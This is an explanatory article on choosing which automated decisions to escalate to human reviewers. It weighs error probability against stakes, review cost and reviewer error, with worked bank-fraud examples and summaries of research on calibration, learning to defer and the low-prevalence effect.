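# Escalating automated decisions by stakes rather than by model uncertainty

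## What does it mean to escalate a decision by its stakes?

An automated system escalates a case when it passes the case to a person who can change the decision. Banks, hospitals, online platforms and companies that run AI agents rely on escalation because their software decides far more cases than their staff could read, and some of those decisions are wrong. They need a rule, usually called a trigger, for choosing which cases a person sees. The common trigger is model uncertainty, the model's own signal that it may be wrong. Escalating by stakes means choosing cases by how much harm a wrong decision would cause, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

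Suppose a bank uses a model to check each outgoing payment for signs of fraud and either release or block it. The model handles 100,000 payments a day, and the fraud team has time to review 500. The other 99,500 decisions take effect without human review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that read financial documents, formalizes this arrangement. It divides documents into an auto-accept set and a review set, and limits the share in the review set to what the available reviewers can handle. It also counts the loss that remains after human review, since reviewers make mistakes too.

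The same paper requires a review policy to state what evidence the reviewer sees and what the reviewer may do, such as confirm or correct the output. Escalation differs from notification because the reviewer can act on the decision. If the analyst at the bank can only note that a payment looked odd, the decision has not been escalated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly requires, for software agents, that a named person or role own the decision, because otherwise escalation cannot end in a verdict for which anyone is accountable.

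### Confidence, error probability and calibration

A model of this kind usually attaches a confidence score to its output, and model uncertainty usually means a low score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes systems for matching database records that accept confident matches, reject clear mismatches and send uncertain pairs to a person. The paper proposes the same division for fraud detection and medical images. The second opinion can also come from another machine. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an automated judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold, and a stronger, more expensive judge handles the remaining cases. This rule minimises spending subject to an accuracy target, which sets how many errors the user will tolerate but does not account for how serious each error is.

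The bank needs the error probability, the estimated chance that the automated decision on this case is wrong. A confidence score supplies it only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that 80% of the answers to which a model assigns 80% should be correct. Suppose the payment model reports 95% confidence on 1,000 payments. If it is well calibrated, about 50 of those decisions are wrong. If the bank checks them later and finds 120 wrong, the error probability at that score was 12%, not 5%, which the bank could not have known from the score alone.

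Gaps this large do occur. Michael and colleagues tested eleven large language models (systems that generate text), all from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and answered 79% of questions correctly. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy tests, but when they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves an average 34.2% chance of being right, and the true chance was 9.6%.

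In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) let eight language models either implement their own prediction or hand the decision to a human, in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, and found that the estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but in single conditions its estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. A bank has reason to worry about this pattern because large payments are rare, so a model could be badly overconfident about them and still show good calibration across all payments.

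### What the stakes consist of

The stakes of an automated decision are the size of the harm if it is wrong. If a model releases two fraudulent payments to accounts the customer has never used before, one of 50 euros and one of 20,000 euros, the loss is 50 euros on the first and up to 20,000 on the second. The amount is a good guide to the stakes here, but they also depend on what the model decided. If it blocks a genuine payment of 20,000 euros, the harm is whatever the delay does to the customer. Whether the bank should count that harm as its own is disputed.

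The stakes of a payment are easy to assess because the amount that could be lost is written on the payment order. For a post on a social network, the number of people reached matters more, since a false claim does far more damage when two million people read it than when twelve do. Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, lists three factors that decide which posts its reviewers see first: severity, virality (how quickly people are sharing the post) and the likelihood that the post breaks the rules. The speed of sharing is a sensible factor to consider because review can only prevent future harm.

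A hospital patient whose condition is worsening is a clear example of urgency. If a monitoring system misses the change, the consequences grow by the hour, and a reviewer who looks tomorrow faces a different case from one who looks now. Irreversibility can arise when an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) deletes the wrong file. The owner loses a few minutes if there is a backup, but otherwise the file is gone permanently.

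These components cannot simply be added together, because how much irreversibility raises the stakes depends on how large the loss would be. Irreversibility removes the chance to correct an error and limit the loss. Permanently losing an old shopping list is still trivial, while freezing the account a firm uses to pay wages is serious even though the freeze can be lifted.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an attempt to reduce all this to a single number. The AI developer had its model Claude score nearly a million actions by agents from 1, for no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for possible substantial harm. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. The scores rate the consequences if something goes wrong and leave out how likely that is, as a measure of stakes must. They are rough, because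 Claude saw each action without the longer sequence around it, and Anthropic suspected that some of the riskiest actions were simulations.

### Four combinations of stakes and uncertainty

Stakes and uncertainty can vary independently, so any case falls into one of four cells, with high or low stakes and high or low uncertainty. The table shows the two payments at two levels of confidence each, in cases where the model has decided to release them.

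| | Model 99% confident | Model 60% confident |
|---|---|---|
| **50 euros** | Neither trigger fires; the model decides alone | The uncertainty trigger sends it to a person |
| **20,000 euros** | The stakes trigger sends it to a person | Both triggers send it to a person |

The choice between a stakes trigger and an uncertainty trigger matters only when a decision is high on one measure and low on the other. An analyst who reviews the uncertain 50-euro payment can save at most 50 euros. The expected loss on a payment is the probability of error multiplied by the stakes. If the model is well calibrated, a hundred uncertain 50-euro payments contain about forty errors, which together cost 2,000 euros, while a hundred confident payments of 20,000 euros contain about one error, which costs 20,000 euros. This is a confident high-stakes error, a wrong decision that has large consequences but low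 reported uncertainty. An uncertainty trigger never sends it for review. A stakes trigger does, but the analyst must also read the ninety-nine sound payments and may still miss the error.

Measuring uncertainty better does not remove this difficulty, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in about one of every hundred cases where it is 99% confident. *Careful Judge* (2026), on decisions that people and models make together, includes a scheme that gives each error a score equal to the confidence behind it, so confident errors count as worse than hesitant ones. Two errors made with equal confidence would score the same, whether the payment was 50 euros or 20,000. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) tests confidence and risk separately. Its sample policy automates a case only if confidence is above one threshold, risk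 is below another, and the evidence has sufficient authority. Of the payments in the table, a policy like this would leave only the confident 50-euro one to the model.

### Stakes, risk class and the probability of harm

"Risk" can mean the stakes of a single case, the risk class of a whole system, or the probability of a bad outcome. An escalation rule goes wrong if it uses one of these in place of another.

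The Canadian government classifies whole systems by their impact. Federal departments use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to answer 65 questions about an automated decision system's risks and 41 about its safeguards. Their answers determine which of four impact levels the system receives. These levels reflect factors similar to those that determine stakes. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, Level I decisions often have reversible and brief effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual ones. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the higher levels.

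A department sets the level before the system goes into use, and that level then applies to every case. If a bank classified its payment model this way, a 50-euro payment and a 20,000-euro payment would carry the same label. The label can determine whether people must be involved at all, but it doesn't help the bank choose which 500 of 100,000 payments to escalate.

The probability of a bad outcome is easy to confuse with a confidence score. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a 5% chance of getting worse within a day, and the system raises no alarm. If the model is well calibrated, that decision has a 5% chance of being wrong. For a second patient the model predicts a 90% chance, and the system raises an alarm, which has a 10% chance of being needless. The second patient is at much greater risk of harm, but the model's confidence is fairly high in both cases. It would be lowest for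 a patient at 50%. For decisions between two outcomes, *Careful Judge* therefore defines confidence as the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability.

That formula gives the chance of being right only if the system picks the likelier outcome, and an alarm need not work that way. A hospital that wants to avoid missed cases may set the alarm to sound at a 10% risk. A patient with a 20% risk then sets it off, and there is an 80% chance the alarm is needless. So the probability of error can be calculated from a risk score only if we know which decision the system based on it. The stakes depend on what would happen to the patient if nobody came, which could be equally bad at a score of 5% or 90%, so the score doesn't measure them either.

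Meta's three factors can mislead in the same way. Meta describes severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, which is a probability, though the factor is clearly meant to capture how serious the matter is. The likelihood of violating is also a probability, but not the probability of an error. If a post has a 30% chance of breaking the rules, leaving it up has a 30% chance of being wrong, and taking it down has a 70% chance.

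### Review before or after the effect

When a system escalates a decision to a person, it can hold the decision until the person has reviewed it, or let it take effect and have the person review it afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes both practices among AI agents. Some agents pause for approval before every action that might have consequences, while others act and then present the result for inspection. A third group works alone until a warning signal stops it. The signals listed in the paper include both high stakes, such as irreversible operations and sensitive data, and model uncertainty, such as confidence below a threshold.

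For the 50-euro payment, reviewing it afterwards is usually enough. If an analyst discovers the fraud the next morning, the bank can refund the customer and absorb a small loss. For the 20,000-euro payment, the thief may have emptied the receiving account by then. If so, the analyst can still block the account and report the error to the people who maintain the model, but the money is gone. The same analyst could have prevented that loss by reviewing the payment before it went through the previous evening.

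Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that when an agent works through many steps, human help is worth most before it takes an irreversible action, because such an action can rule out every path to success. The value of help may fall as side effects accumulate, but waiting a little can show whether the agent needs help at all. Lin and colleagues conclude that even an accurate warning must come early enough to allow recovery. They also observe that two runs may be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would rescue one and nothing would rescue the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends placing review where proposed work becomes an external effect, such as publishing a text, changing stored data or messaging a customer.

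Holding a decision for review can itself cause harm. A legitimate payment of 20,000 euros that waits overnight may miss its deadline, and a hospital that held each alarm until a doctor had confirmed it would delay help for the patients who need it most. A post awaiting review spreads if it stays up, and its author is silenced if it is taken down. Urgency and irreversibility both raise the stakes, but urgency favours acting at once while irreversibility favours waiting.

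A designer can sometimes avoid the choice by making the effect reversible. If the agent moves files to a folder that keeps them for thirty days, a person can check the deletions afterwards instead of approving them in advance. There may be few actions that can't be made reversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface are irreversible, again by Claude's own classification and for the customers of a single company. At that rate, holding only irreversible actions for approval would rarely interrupt the agents. The share doesn't measure how much harm those actions could do, though, and Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer.

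## What rule follows from weighing the chance of error against its cost?

To decide which payments to check, whether before they go out or the next morning, a bank needs to know the cost of an analyst's time as well as the probability of error and the stakes.

### One price for every error

An early answer from pattern recognition is Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which gives an optimum rule for a system that may decline to classify an input and relates its error rate to how often it declines. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* sets out the same problem by assigning one penalty to a wrong answer and another to declining. The system should decline when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for declining.

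A system that escalates declines to decide and asks a person instead. Let *p* be the probability of error, *L* the stakes (the loss if the decision is wrong) and *c* the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected loss is *pL* if the system decides alone, while escalating costs the bank *c*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c/L*.

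Chow's rule assumes that every error costs the same, so *c/L*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, is the same for all cases, and only uncertainty determines which ones are escalated. The system escalates any decision when its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Any fixed threshold therefore implies an assumption about costs, even if nobody chose it with costs in mind. A bank that escalates every decision below 90% confidence is acting as if an error cost ten times as much as a review. If a review costs 5 euros, the bank is treating every error as a 50-euro loss, even on a payment of 20,000 euros.

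### Letting the cost vary from case to case

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the more general principle that the best decision in each case is the one with the lowest expected cost. A decision's expected cost is the sum of its costs under every possible truth, each weighted by the probability of that truth. The costs may differ from case to case, and they need not be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

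One of his examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a 50-dollar transaction once the probability of fraud passes about 23%, and a 20,000-dollar transaction once it passes about 2%. This means it can be right to refuse a large transaction that is very probably legitimate. But the threshold never drops much below 2%, because the income lost by refusing legitimate transactions also grows with the amount.

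Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known set of German credit data came with a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. The 1 is a profit the bank failed to make, and the 5 is money it lost. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The same mistake is easy to make with escalation, for instance by counting a prevented fraud both as a loss avoided and as a benefit of review.

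Elkan's bank chooses between approving and refusing. Escalation adds a third option, paying a person to review the case. Review is still worth its price when *p* > *c/L*, but *L* is now specific to each case. If the model is well calibrated, its confidence in a decision is 1 − *p*, so the system should escalate when that confidence is below 1 − *c/L*. The table applies this rule to a review that costs 5 euros.

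| Loss if the decision is wrong | Escalate if the error probability is above | Escalate if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | 100% | never |
| 50 euros | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 euros | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 20,000 euros | 0.025% | 0.99975 |

The rule lets the model decide only one of the earlier examples, the 50-euro payment with 99% confidence, because its expected loss is 50 cents. The expected loss is 20 euros on the 50-euro payment with 60% confidence and 200 euros, forty times the cost of the review, on the 20,000-euro payment with 99% confidence.

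The bottom row of the table is hard to use in practice. A confidence of 0.99975 corresponds to one error in 4,000 decisions. To be 95% sure that the error rate is that low, the bank would have to check about 12,000 such decisions and find no errors. Few banks have that many large payments with known outcomes. The rule comes close to "always review" for the largest payments, because the bank can't establish that the model is reliable enough to be used without review.

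### A threshold for bank fraud

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives this threshold for bank transfers. If the system passes a fraudulent transfer, the bank loses the amount. If the system flags a transfer, the bank pays a fixed cost to investigate it and contact the customer, whether or not it turns out to be fraud. The system should therefore flag a transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds the investigation cost divided by the amount. In the paper's example, a 1,000-euro transfer has a 10% probability of being fraudulent and investigating it costs 10 euros, so the threshold is 1%. The bank should investigate even though the transfer is 90% likely to be legitimate, because letting it through has an expected loss of 100 euros.

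Flagging a transfer in this scheme is close to escalating it, because somebody investigates the flagged transfer. The scheme assumes that the investigation always finds the truth and that a legitimate customer suffers nothing beyond the fixed cost. Höppner and colleagues note that a bank could replace the fixed cost with one that reflects how much the interruption bothers the customer.

Höppner and colleagues then tested whether building the costs into the model's training helps. Logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (a method that combines many small decision trees) are normally trained to fit the data as closely as possible. They altered both methods to minimise the average expected cost instead. They compared the altered versions with the ordinary ones on a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and on 31,763 transactions from a large bank, 506 of them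 fraudulent.

On the card data, the altered logistic regression lowered total costs by an average of 2,005.83 euros and the altered trees by 169.44 euros, which is at most about a cent per transaction. On the bank data, the gains were 0.62 and 3.25 euros per transfer, which would add up quickly at a bank that handles 100,000 transactions a day. The difference is probably largely due to the size of the frauds. About a third of the card frauds were below 1.10 euros, while about a third of the bank frauds were above 5,000 euros.

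On the bank data, the altered logistic regression saved the most money but had the worst F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right. A bank that chose its model by F1 would have rejected this one. On the card data, the altered models did better on both savings and F1.

Höppner and colleagues applied a threshold that depends on the amount to every model, old and new, so the differences in results come from the training alone. Their experiments therefore do not measure how much a bank gains by replacing a fixed threshold with this one.

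The altered training also makes the scores less useful for escalation. Suppose a transfer has a true fraud probability *p* and the model gives it a score *s*. Training then minimises *s* times the investigation cost plus (1 − *s*)*p* times the amount. This is a straight line in *s*, so it is lowest when *s* is as near as possible to 0 or to 1. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the extremes, whereas the threshold is meant for calibrated probabilities. The yes-or-no decision may still be right, but the score becomes a poor guide to how likely an error is, which a bank needs to know if it has to rank cases for review. Elkan advised training the model on the data as they are and bringing in the costs afterwards, when computing the decision.

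### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has always been right. A real analyst misses some of the model's errors and sometimes overturns a decision that was correct. Let *d* be the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *M* the harm done by overturning one of those. On average a review prevents a loss of *pdL* and causes a loss of (1 − *p*)*fM*, which gives

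value of review = *p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)*·f·M* − *c*.

Suppose a model would release a 20,000-euro payment and has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The analyst catches 80% of frauds, wrongly blocks 1% of genuine payments, and costs 5 euros per review. The review prevents an expected fraud loss of 80 euros. If blocking a genuine payment does 2,000 euros of harm, the expected cost of wrongful blocks is about 20 euros, and the review is worth about 55 euros. If it does 20,000 euros of harm, perhaps because the payment was a deposit on a house and the sale falls through, the expected cost is 199 euros. The review then loses about 124 euros, and the bank would do better to let the model decide. The review breaks even when the harm from blocking a genuine payment, *M*, is about 7,500 euros.

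A larger payment doesn't help if the harm of a wrong block grows along with it. With *M* equal to *L*, the same analyst does more harm than good at every amount, and the net loss increases with the size of the payment. High stakes alone therefore do not justify review. The error probability also has to be high enough, and solving the formula for *p* shows how high:

*p* > (*c* + *fM*) / (*dL* + *fM*).

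For the house deposit this comes to about 1.3%, so the bank should escalate when the model is less than 98.7% confident. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for the same payment was 99.975%.

When both kinds of mistake do the same harm, the value of review simplifies to the stakes multiplied by the difference between the model's error probability and the reviewer's, minus the cost of the review. In the example, the model is wrong 0.5% of the time and the reviewer about 1.1% of the time, so the review makes matters worse. Higher stakes magnify the effect of this difference, whether it favors the model or the reviewer.

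*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) bases a triage method on this difference. The test case was deciding from retinal photographs whether people with diabetes needed to see a specialist. Doctors made the wrong decision in about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in about 4%. Dividing the cases well between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Doctors did better than the algorithm on about 5% of the images, and because they no longer had to read the easy ones, several could look at each hard one.

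Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict the doctors' errors, then used both to choose the cases. Ranking cases by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both full automation and doctors working without the algorithm, but by a smaller margin. Uncertainty alone identified 35% of the images as a group on which the algorithm made no errors, while the two predictors identified 44%. The main analysis counted every wrong decision equally, so it shows the value of estimating human error but doesn't account for the stakes.

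Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied escalation when errors have unequal costs and the reviewer can make mistakes. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be above 18°C on a given day, since water that warm can harm migrating salmon. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, the system should escalate a prediction of safe water when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of warm water only when that chance exceeds 33%.

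Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on escalated cases. In this study the model was right on 93.05% of escalated days, about the same as on all days, because the rule also escalates fairly confident predictions when a miss would be expensive. Simulated reviewers who were 90% accurate lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%. A rule that accounted for the reviewer's accuracy escalated less when the reviewer was less accurate. With a 70% accurate reviewer, it reduced the share of escalated days from 44.0% to 36.8% and the daily cost from 1.994 to 1.563.

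Even that improved figure was much worse than using no reviewer. Yu and colleagues also tried a version without review that lowered the probability at which the model predicted a warm day, because misses were so costly. It cost 0.596 a day, compared with 0.567 for their own escalation rule with a perfect reviewer. An organisation should therefore adjust the automated decision to the costs first, then ask what review would add. Otherwise it may credit its reviewers with savings that changing the threshold would have achieved at no cost.

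### When there are more cases than minutes

The cost *c* covers the analyst's pay for the time a review takes, but not the value of reviewing other payments in that time, which is usually larger when there are too few analysts. The bank should therefore rank cases by the value of review per minute, work down the list, and stop when the time runs out. The capacity price is approximately the value per minute of the last case reviewed. Reviewing a case worth less per minute would take time from a more valuable one.

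Suppose a perfect reviewer needs five minutes for each of the two payments described earlier. Reviewing the confident 20,000-euro payment is worth 195 euros, or 39 euros a minute. Reviewing the uncertain 50-euro payment is worth 15 euros, or 3 euros a minute. A third payment might be worth 240 euros to review but need forty minutes of phone calls, or 6 euros a minute. If the capacity price is 10 euros a minute, the analyst should review only the first. Reviewing either of the others would bring in more than the analyst is paid for the time, but less than the 10 euros a minute that the time is worth. A capacity price that high is also a reason to hire, since another hour of review would bring in close to 600 euros after pay.

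Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for reviews that all take equally long. A team with room for *k* reviews minimizes cost by escalating the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, stopping early if the saving reaches zero. Without that stopping rule, a team with a fixed quota of 500 reviews a day may review cases where its own mistakes outweigh the model's. The proof also implies that each additional review saves no more than the one before it.

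The capacity price changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can pass questions to experts with limited time. In its analysis, the cost of deferring depends on the state of the queue and includes both the experts' work and the delay to waiting cases. At a bank, a payment worth 8 euros a minute may deserve a review at nine in the morning, when the analysts have no more valuable cases to review, but not at four in the afternoon. Even in the morning, it may be wise to keep some analyst time free if large payments tend to arrive later.

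### Estimating the quantities

For each case, the rule needs the probability that the model is wrong and the probability that a reviewer would get it right. Chow's rule uses only the model's error probability. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the alternative, learning to defer, to a 2018 paper by Madras and others, who objected that rejection rules ignore how well the human performs. Learning to defer trains a system on past cases with known outcomes and human decisions, so that it learns which cases people handle better than the model.

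Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe the standard form, in which a system that answers incurs a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If it defers, it incurs a cost that depends on the expert and the case. A common choice is again 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the system learns to minimise the number of errors, regardless of how serious they are. In a second form, the model is already trained and counts as one of the experts, so each option has its own cost for each case. This form can easily include stakes, because a wrong decision on a 20,000-euro payment can be given a cost of 20,000.

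Losses of this kind jump from one value to another, which makes them very hard to minimise directly, so learning-to-defer methods minimise a smooth substitute. Mao and colleagues prove that their new substitutes lead to the right answer under stated conditions. For example, if the set of rules under consideration contains one with zero loss, minimising the substitute also yields a rule with zero loss. These guarantees apply to the training procedure and cannot make up for costs that somebody entered wrongly.

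Alves and colleagues built a system called DeCCaF for teams with limited time. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to decide a given case correctly. A solver then assigns cases in batches to get the best decisions from the team without exceeding any analyst's capacity. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a company's records usually contain. Earlier methods for teams assumed every analyst had judged every case.

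The researchers tested DeCCaF on alerts about possibly fraudulent applications for bank accounts, with teams of nine analysts. On average it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4%. It did significantly better than an established learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. The analysts were synthetic. The researchers generated their decisions with formulas that made errors more likely on some applications than on others. Real analysts get tired, and their mistakes may be harder to predict. Even with synthetic analysts, the second model's ranking of which human decisions would be correct was worse than chance in the two scenarios where a false alarm cost least.

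The test provides limited evidence about escalation by stakes, for two reasons. First, it assigned one cost to every missed fraud and another to every wrongly rejected customer. Alves and colleagues leave costs that vary from case to case, as in transaction fraud, to future work. Second, the automated model received only about a tenth of the alerts, so the 8.4% mostly reflects how well the system divided work among the analysts and is weak evidence of how many cases should go to people.

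A more elaborate estimate of the error probability isn't always worth having. Yu and colleagues trained a model that combined six kinds of signal to predict when their river model would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the river model's own confidence did, but Chow's rule using that confidence cost 0.416 a day, against 0.567 with the learned estimate, and escalated fewer days. The learned estimate had to be accurate near the 1% threshold, and there were only 1,195 examples to learn from. When Yu and colleagues made a model overconfident on purpose, the learned estimate cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. It beat Chow's rule on six of 13 ordinary models. Much of its advantage seems to come from correcting badly calibrated confidence, which a simpler adjustment can do just as well. These figures come from one task with invented costs, so they may not carry over to a bank.

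The estimates also fail when conditions change. Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other stations, where between 33.6% and 82.8% of its predictions were wrong. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every day's data at every station, so the system sent everything to review. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time.

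Collecting the data for these estimates also takes reviewers' time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) sets a budget for the questions put to experts during training. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system learns while in use, from human feedback that arrives late and only on the cases it deferred. A bank using such a system learns nothing about the payments it never escalates, including those where the model is confident and an undetected error would cost the most. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, partly out of fairness, because a system that sends the hardest cases to the best analyst will make that analyst look worse than the others. The random cases would also supply fresh data for estimating how often each analyst is right.

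## What does each signal miss when used alone?

A hypothetical day at the bank lets us count what each ranking misses. The model releases 10,000 payments, and its error probabilities are well calibrated. Reviewers catch every error in the payments they read, and each error they don't catch costs the full amount of the payment. The payments fall into four groups.

| Payments | Amount (euros) | Error probability | Expected errors | Expected loss per payment (euros) | Expected loss of the group (euros) |
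|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 50 | 0.5% | 37.5 | 0.25 | 1,875 |
| 1,500 | 50 | 20% | 300 | 10 | 15,000 |
| 950 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 4.75 | 100 | 95,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 10% | 5 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

The doubtful small payments contain 86% of the errors but only 7% of the expected loss. Nearly half of the expected loss is in the fifty doubtful large payments, which contain five errors.

Suppose the analysts have time for 500 reviews. If the bank ranks payments by uncertainty, all 500 reviews go to doubtful small payments. A fifth of these are wrong, so the analysts catch 100 errors, worth 5,000 euros in total. If the bank ranks by amount, 1,000 payments tie for the top rank, so it picks 500 of them at random, on average 475 confident ones and 25 doubtful ones. The analysts then catch an average of 2.375 + 2.5 = 4.875 errors, worth 97,500 euros. If the bank ranks by expected loss, the analysts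 review all 50 doubtful large payments and 450 of the confident ones. They catch an average of 5 + 2.25 = 7.25 errors, worth 145,000 euros.

The next table gives the loss prevented, in euros, for teams of three sizes.

| Reviews | Ranked by uncertainty | Ranked by amount | Ranked by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 9,750 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 97,500 | 145,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 195,000 | 195,000 |

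Ranking by amount saves about a tenth as much as ranking by expected loss when the team does 50 reviews, two thirds as much at 500, and the same at 1,000, which is enough to cover every large payment. Ranking by amount doesn't distinguish between 20,000-euro payments, so each review saves an average of 195 euros, however many the team does. Ranking by expected loss puts reviews worth 2,000 euros before those worth 100 euros, so a small team loses the most by ignoring the error probability.

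Ranking by uncertainty does so badly here partly because the example uses amounts that differ by a factor of 400 and error probabilities that differ by a factor of only 40. If the large payments were 500 euros instead of 20,000, ranking by amount would save about 2,440 euros with 500 reviews, and ranking by uncertainty would still save 5,000. The two would save the same amount if the large payments were a little over 1,000 euros. Which signal works better alone depends on how widely each varies across the bank's own cases.

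### Small doubtful cases fill the queue

When payments are ranked by uncertainty, analysts must review 1,500 small payments before they reach the first large one with high uncertainty. A team that can review 500 payments a day never reaches it. The 950 large payments with low uncertainty rank even lower, tied with 7,500 small ones, so the errors among them go through unreviewed.

The bank could easily overlook this. The 500 reviews cost 2,500 euros at 5 euros each and save 5,000 euros, so the queue pays for itself. The analysts also catch 100 errors a day, compared with about seven under the expected-loss ranking, so a manager who counts errors would think the queue is working well.

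A full queue also delays every case in it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes platforms that send posts to human reviewers when a predicted harm score falls between two fixed thresholds. When many borderline posts arrive at once, the review queue overflows, and posts that are still online can keep doing harm while they wait. Lykouris and Weng propose admitting a post to the queue only if the loss from leaving it unreviewed exceeds the loss from the congestion it adds.

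### Reviewers who rarely find an error

Most large payments are routine, such as supplier invoices, salary runs and house purchases. Of the 500 payments that reach analysts under the amount ranking, about 495 are fine. If ten analysts share the work, each finds an error roughly every two days. Ranking by expected loss barely improves on this, because only 1.5% of the payments it selects are wrong, compared with 20% in the uncertainty queue.

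People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with artificial baggage in which screeners missed targets four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. The error rate in the amount-ranked queue is also about 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished between people's ability to tell a target from everything else and the amount of evidence people want before reporting one. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, but their ability to recognise targets did not reliably change. This suggests that an analyst who rarely sees fraud can still recognise it but needs more evidence before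 reporting it. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller than the pooled estimate, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The effect also appears at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to a hospital's breast-screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in that session.

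Mind wandering may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when the target appeared on 10% of screens than on 50%, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, and searching for a T among Ls is very different from reviewing a payment file.

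Adding more reviewers may not catch more errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Voting favours whichever answer reviewers are more likely to give, even if it is wrong. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting an error, the chance that a majority spots it is only 35%.

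Reviewers may not notice that they are missing anything. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects. When they failed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. That last figure is based on six people, and an earlier visible failure made no difference over the whole study, so it is only a hint that vigilance fades quickly.

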